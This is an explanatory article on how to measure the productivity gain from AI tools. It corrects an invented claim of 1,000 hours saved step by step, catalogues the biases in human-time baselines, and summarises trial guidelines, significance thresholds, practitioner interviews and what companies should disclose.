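Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits (methods of attacking software flaws). To measure uplift, researchers would have to give such tasks to people with and without AI. Estimates of how long the tasks take people without AI would help researchers choose the time limit. If a break-in takes a typical specialist 20 hours, most specialists without AI would fail under a 10-hour limit and most would succeed under a 40-hour one. The same AI could therefore appear essential in the first trial and barely useful in the second.

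## What a sound human-time baseline requires

Most claims of time saved contain several errors. Some overstate how much AI helped and others understate it, so correcting only one kind can make the estimate less accurate.

Suppose a company announces that its AI coding agents did 1,000 hours of work in 100 hours. The claim covers one month in a team of four software engineers. The agents attempted 100 tasks and ran for an hour on each. An LLM judge estimated that an experienced engineer would need ten hours per task, which gives a speedup factor of 10. The table corrects this claim one step at a time, using invented numbers.

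| Correction | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim as announced | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Remove failed work | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| Remove work nobody would have done without AI | 600 | 70 | 8.6 |
| Use the team's own speed | 300 | 70 | 4.3 |
| Add prompting, waiting, checking and rework | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Match the usual quality | 300 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Include the rest of the month | 700 | 600 | 1.17 |
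| Stop counting parallel hours twice | 750 | 600 | 1.25 |
| Restore tasks missing from the baseline | 825 | 600 | 1.38 |
| Add the value of new work | 960 | 640 | 1.5 |

### Corrections that lower the figure

The team threw away the agents' results on 10 tasks and dropped those tasks. That removes 100 hours from the baseline, but the time with AI stays at 100 hours, because time spent on failed attempts still counts as time spent using agents.

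Nobody would have done another 30 of the tasks, mostly dashboards and small tools, without AI. These come out of both columns, since the aim at this stage is to find the speedup on work the team would have done anyway.

The judge's ten-hour estimate assumed an engineer who did not know the company's code. The team's own engineers average five hours per task when they do similar work by hand, so using their time halves the baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a much larger gap between contractors and maintainers. If the company would otherwise have hired a contractor, the judge's ten hours might be about right.

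So far, the time with AI includes only the 70 hours the agents ran, all of which the engineers recorded as waiting. The engineers also spent 20 hours writing instructions, 60 checking the results and 30 on rework, which brings the total to 180 hours.

The agents wrote fewer tests and less documentation than the team normally would, and bringing their work up to the usual standard takes another 20 hours. Differences in quality can cancel nearly all of a time saving. Lijo re-examines an experiment in which researchers gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. AI made them 1.44 times as fast per answer, but only about 1.02 times as fast per correct answer.

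Finally, the engineers worked 640 hours that month. They spent 200 on these tasks and 40 on the dashboards and other extras, which leaves 400 hours of meetings, design and customer support that AI did not speed up. Including those hours brings the factor down to 1.17.

The part of a job that AI leaves unchanged can limit savings in calendar time even more than savings in working time. In a note on how its own projects might change, METR (2026) suggests that running experiments, collecting data from people and waiting for feedback could take up the vast majority of a project's duration once agents do the rest in minutes.

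### Corrections that raise the figure

Time records show that the engineers did other work during 50 of the 70 hours they had recorded as waiting. Those 50 hours count as part of the month's other work, so the AI-assisted tasks took 150 hours instead of 200.

The baseline of five hours per task is also too short. The engineers set it by doing tasks by hand, but they left out the kind they most disliked doing without AI, as many developers in METR's second trial did. Five of the 60 tasks were of that kind and would have taken 20 hours each by hand, so the baseline for all 60 should be 375 hours instead of 300.

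The 30 extra tasks still need a value. One of them converted an old billing program from a programming language nobody on the team knows. The team could not have done this task, so it has no baseline in hours. Instead, the manager can estimate how many hours of the team's ordinary work she would have given up to get it done. She estimates 120 hours for the billing program and 15 for the other 29 extras combined. Including this value and the 40 hours the extras took gives a final factor of 1.5.

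The order of the steps does not affect the final figure, but it affects how important each step looks. The 20 hours for quality lower the factor from 1.7 to 1.5 in the table, but would have lowered the original claim from 10 to 8.3 if applied first.

The company announced a saving of 900 hours. By the corrected figures, AI saved 225 hours on work the team would have done anyway, and the engineers spent 40 of those on the extras. The remaining 185 hours still gave each engineer more than a week of free time. Even if the agents had needed no human time, the team could have been only 1.8 times as fast at its existing work, because 450 of the 825 hours for that work involved no AI.

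### Distortions and their directions

| Distortion | How it arises | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Failed work | The baseline includes output that nobody used | Too high |
| Task substitution | The baseline includes work worth less than the time it would have taken | Too high as a measure of value |
| Wrong worker | The baseline describes someone other than the person who would have done the work | Too high if that person is slower, too low if faster |
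| Missing human time | The time with AI leaves out prompting, checking or later fixes | Too high |
| Unequal quality | The two results are not equally good | Too high if the AI-assisted work is worse, too low if better |
| Untouched work | Someone applies the factor for AI-assisted tasks to a whole job | Too high |
| Publication bias | Companies publish their best results | Too high |
| Lost practice | People have become slower without AI | Too high compared with how they used to work |
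| Discouraged control group | People without AI try less hard | Too high |
| Competitive control group | People without AI try harder than usual | Too low |
| Control group uses AI | The two groups work in similar ways | Too close to no effect |
| Parallel hours | People count the same hour under several tasks | Too low |
| Withheld tasks and missing participants | People avoid doing the tasks AI helps with most by hand | Usually too low |
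| Failed human attempts | The baseline counts only people who finished | Too low |
| Newly possible work | The work has no baseline, so the study leaves it out | Too low |

Using old project plans as the baseline can make the gain from AI look too high or too low, but it may more often make it look too low. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, writes that software teams' estimates are nearly always too optimistic, and that the exceptions are usually padded for political reasons.

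People's estimates may be more accurate for work without AI than for work with it. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a preregistered study from 2026, 1,237 people predicted how long simple mental tasks would take. Their predictions were accurate for working alone, but they expected AI to make them significantly faster, and it did not. They did not make this mistake about help from another person. If the same is true of longer work, companies could remove much of the error in surveys by recording the time with AI and asking workers to estimate only the time without it. Participants also found the tasks less effortful with AI, a benefit that measuring hours does not capture.

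An average task time can also hide delays for the rest of an organisation. *Queue & AI* (2026) recommends that studies report the full range of task times, including later rework. Suppose requests reach a specialist at random, one every 75 minutes on average. Without AI, each takes her exactly an hour, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of two hours before she starts a request. With AI, nine in ten requests take 30 minutes, but one in ten takes five hours because of an error. Her average time per request falls to 57 minutes, but the average wait rises to about four and a half hours because each five-hour request delays everyone behind it.

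### The 2026 guidelines for trials

The most detailed standard so far is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which sets out five principles and 33 guidelines. Each principle corresponds to a question about a trial:

- **Construct validity:** does the trial measure what it claims to measure?
- **Internal validity:** did access to AI cause the difference?
- **External validity:** to which people, tasks and AI models does the result apply?
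- **Statistical conclusion validity:** how large is the effect, and how certain is it?
- **Transparency, repeatability and verification:** can other people check the work and get the same result?

A good score on one principle can't make up for a bad score on another. For example, a well-run trial that counts lines of code can show that AI caused people to write more code, but not that they became more productive.

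Under the guidelines, researchers should define the population by professional skill and experience with AI, and measure both before assigning anyone to a group. With fewer than 500 participants, they should also balance the groups on these measures. Otherwise, the control group may be slower simply because it happens to contain more beginners.

The groups with and without AI should otherwise work under identical conditions, including the same software. For example, the control group might use the same interface with the AI features switched off. Researchers should log active and idle time, because people with AI may simply try harder. Researchers should also apply the same quality standard to both groups and choose one main outcome in advance.

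Another guideline is that the main analysis should compare the groups as originally assigned, even if some people in the AI group never used AI or some in the control group did. Dropping those people could make the groups less comparable. As a secondary result, researchers can estimate the effect on people who actually used AI.

The guidelines also include a template for stating results. The result of METR's first trial fits it well. Among 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, being allowed to use AI tools in early 2025 lengthened tasks by an estimated 19% (2% to 39%), compared with working without generative AI. Applying this estimate to other developers or later tools would require more evidence. "AI did 1,000 hours of work in 100" can't fit the template because it omits who would have done the work and how.

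### The 0.005 threshold

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if, when AI has no effect, chance would produce a result at least that large less than 5% of the time. The guidelines lower this threshold to 0.5% (p < 0.005) for new claims about the effects of AI. The stated reasons are that early studies set precedents for a young field and that researchers in it can analyse the same data in many ways. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and very large preregistered trials.

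By this standard, the 19% slowdown in METR's trial is only suggestive, since the standard error Lijo reports gives a p-value of about 0.03. The 56% time saving in the first Copilot trial easily meets it, with a p-value of about 0.001. Meeting it does not make the Copilot trial a better guide to ordinary programming, because the threshold only guards against chance results.

The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results typically vary). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, a trial needs roughly 100 people per group at the usual threshold and 170 at the stricter one. With 100 per group, the chance at the stricter threshold falls to about 50%. Testing whether AI helps novices more than experts requires about four times as many people.

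Trials that assign tasks instead of people face similar costs. Lijo calculates that METR's design would need about 1,350 tasks, instead of 246, to reliably detect a 10% change in time, or about 2,300 with the stricter threshold. If tasks take two hours each and developers earn the $150 an hour that METR first paid, their time would cost about $400,000 for 1,350 tasks and $700,000 for 2,300.

Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The paper acknowledges that small teams may find them demanding, but argues against a reduced version because the guidelines depend on one another. That is reasonable for a trial that will influence regulation. A company that can't afford a trial would still improve greatly on an LLM judge's estimate alone by recording its engineers' time and asking them which tasks they would have done anyway.

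### What practitioners report

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they had invited, all of whom had run such trials. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company. The 16 trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants, about a third of what the 0.005 threshold requires for an effect of 0.4. Interviewees did not expect to publish three of the trials, for commercial or security reasons.

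Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges. Three of them affect the baseline most:

- **Controls:** People already use AI in their everyday work, so it is hard to say what a realistic comparison without it would be.
- **AI literacy:** The interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to gain little from AI, and the same people to gain much more after six months of learning to use it.
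- **Changing models:** A developer may update a model in the middle of a trial without telling anyone. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity trial, noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name had not changed.

A comparison can be biased if one group happens to contain more skilled AI users. Researchers can measure people's skill in advance, balance the groups or train everyone. Training makes the comparison fairer, but the result then describes trained users instead of people as they are.

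If the AI product is updated during a trial and everyone with AI gets the update at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, they have effectively used different models.

Interviewees proposed shared conventions for choosing controls. Researchers would describe the tools or working methods that AI replaces, and use a standard set of permitted tools for common settings such as academic research. Paskov and colleagues also distinguish a control group, which belongs to one trial, from a baseline used to compare results across trials or over time. A trial could therefore give its control group today's search engines and also compare its result with what people could do in 2023. A moving reference point can hide a gradual increase, which one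 interviewee described with the phrase "boiling frog".

Another proposal is for developers to provide versioned snapshots, copies of a model that stay the same for the whole trial. Researchers could use them through a secure system, so developers would not have to release dangerous models publicly. Snapshots depend on developers' cooperation, and their results can become outdated. After a year-long trial, researchers would know exactly which model they had tested, but most people might have stopped using it.

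### What a claim should disclose

How much a company should disclose depends on what people will do with the claim. Each use in the table also requires everything listed for the uses above it.

| Use | What to disclose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Press claim | Whose time the baseline describes, and who or what estimated it | A sentence |
| | What the time with AI includes | A sentence, if the company kept records |
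| | How much of the work failed or would not have happened without AI | A short questionnaire for the people who did it |
| Purchasing decision | Recorded active time, including checking and later fixes | A few weeks of timekeeping |
| | Times by hand for a random sample of tasks | 100 hours of staff time for 20 five-hour tasks |
| | Error rates with and without AI | An expert's time to check finished work without knowing which is which |
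| Estimate of research acceleration | How researchers divided their time before and after AI | Several weeks of time records, plus a reconstruction of the earlier period |
| | Spending on models and experiments as well as staff | Detailed accounts for each project |
| | Results under other reasonable assumptions, and what evidence is missing | Months of analysis, preferably by outsiders |
| Safety threshold | The smallest gain that would matter, chosen before the results | Little money, but less freedom to reinterpret the results |
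| | The exact model, its safeguards and the control group's tools | Secure access for reviewers if the details are sensitive |
| | Success rates and uncertainty for each group | A trial, which can cost over $1 million |

Experts disagree about whether buyers should combine time and money. Shore defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent, so faster delivery is only part of productivity. Lijo recommends reporting the cost of running the AI separately from the minutes saved, because the value of a minute depends on the buyer. Separate figures are more useful in a public claim, since buyers can combine them using their own wages and prices.

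For research, METR (2026) proposes comparing people and AI agents by cost in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. If an agent could achieve the next 1% for $1,000, including failed attempts, it would be cheaper however many hours it ran. This approach needs no baseline in hours, but it still requires a good estimate of what people would achieve with a given budget.

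Estimates of research acceleration can also depend on evidence that the developer keeps secret. Before assessing Anthropic, METR secured the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it. It then published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Listing the missing evidence takes a developer little effort, and it lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

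The sharpest disagreement is over the significance threshold for safety trials. In a trial of fixed size, the 0.005 standard makes false alarms rarer but also makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect, which conflicts with the priority that Vaccaro and colleagues give to avoiding missed dangers. Meeting both the 0.005 standard and their 95% chance of detection would take about 250 people per group for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, compared with the usual 100. If a developer can't run a trial that large, the stricter threshold suits a claim that AI raises productivity better than a claim that a model is safe.
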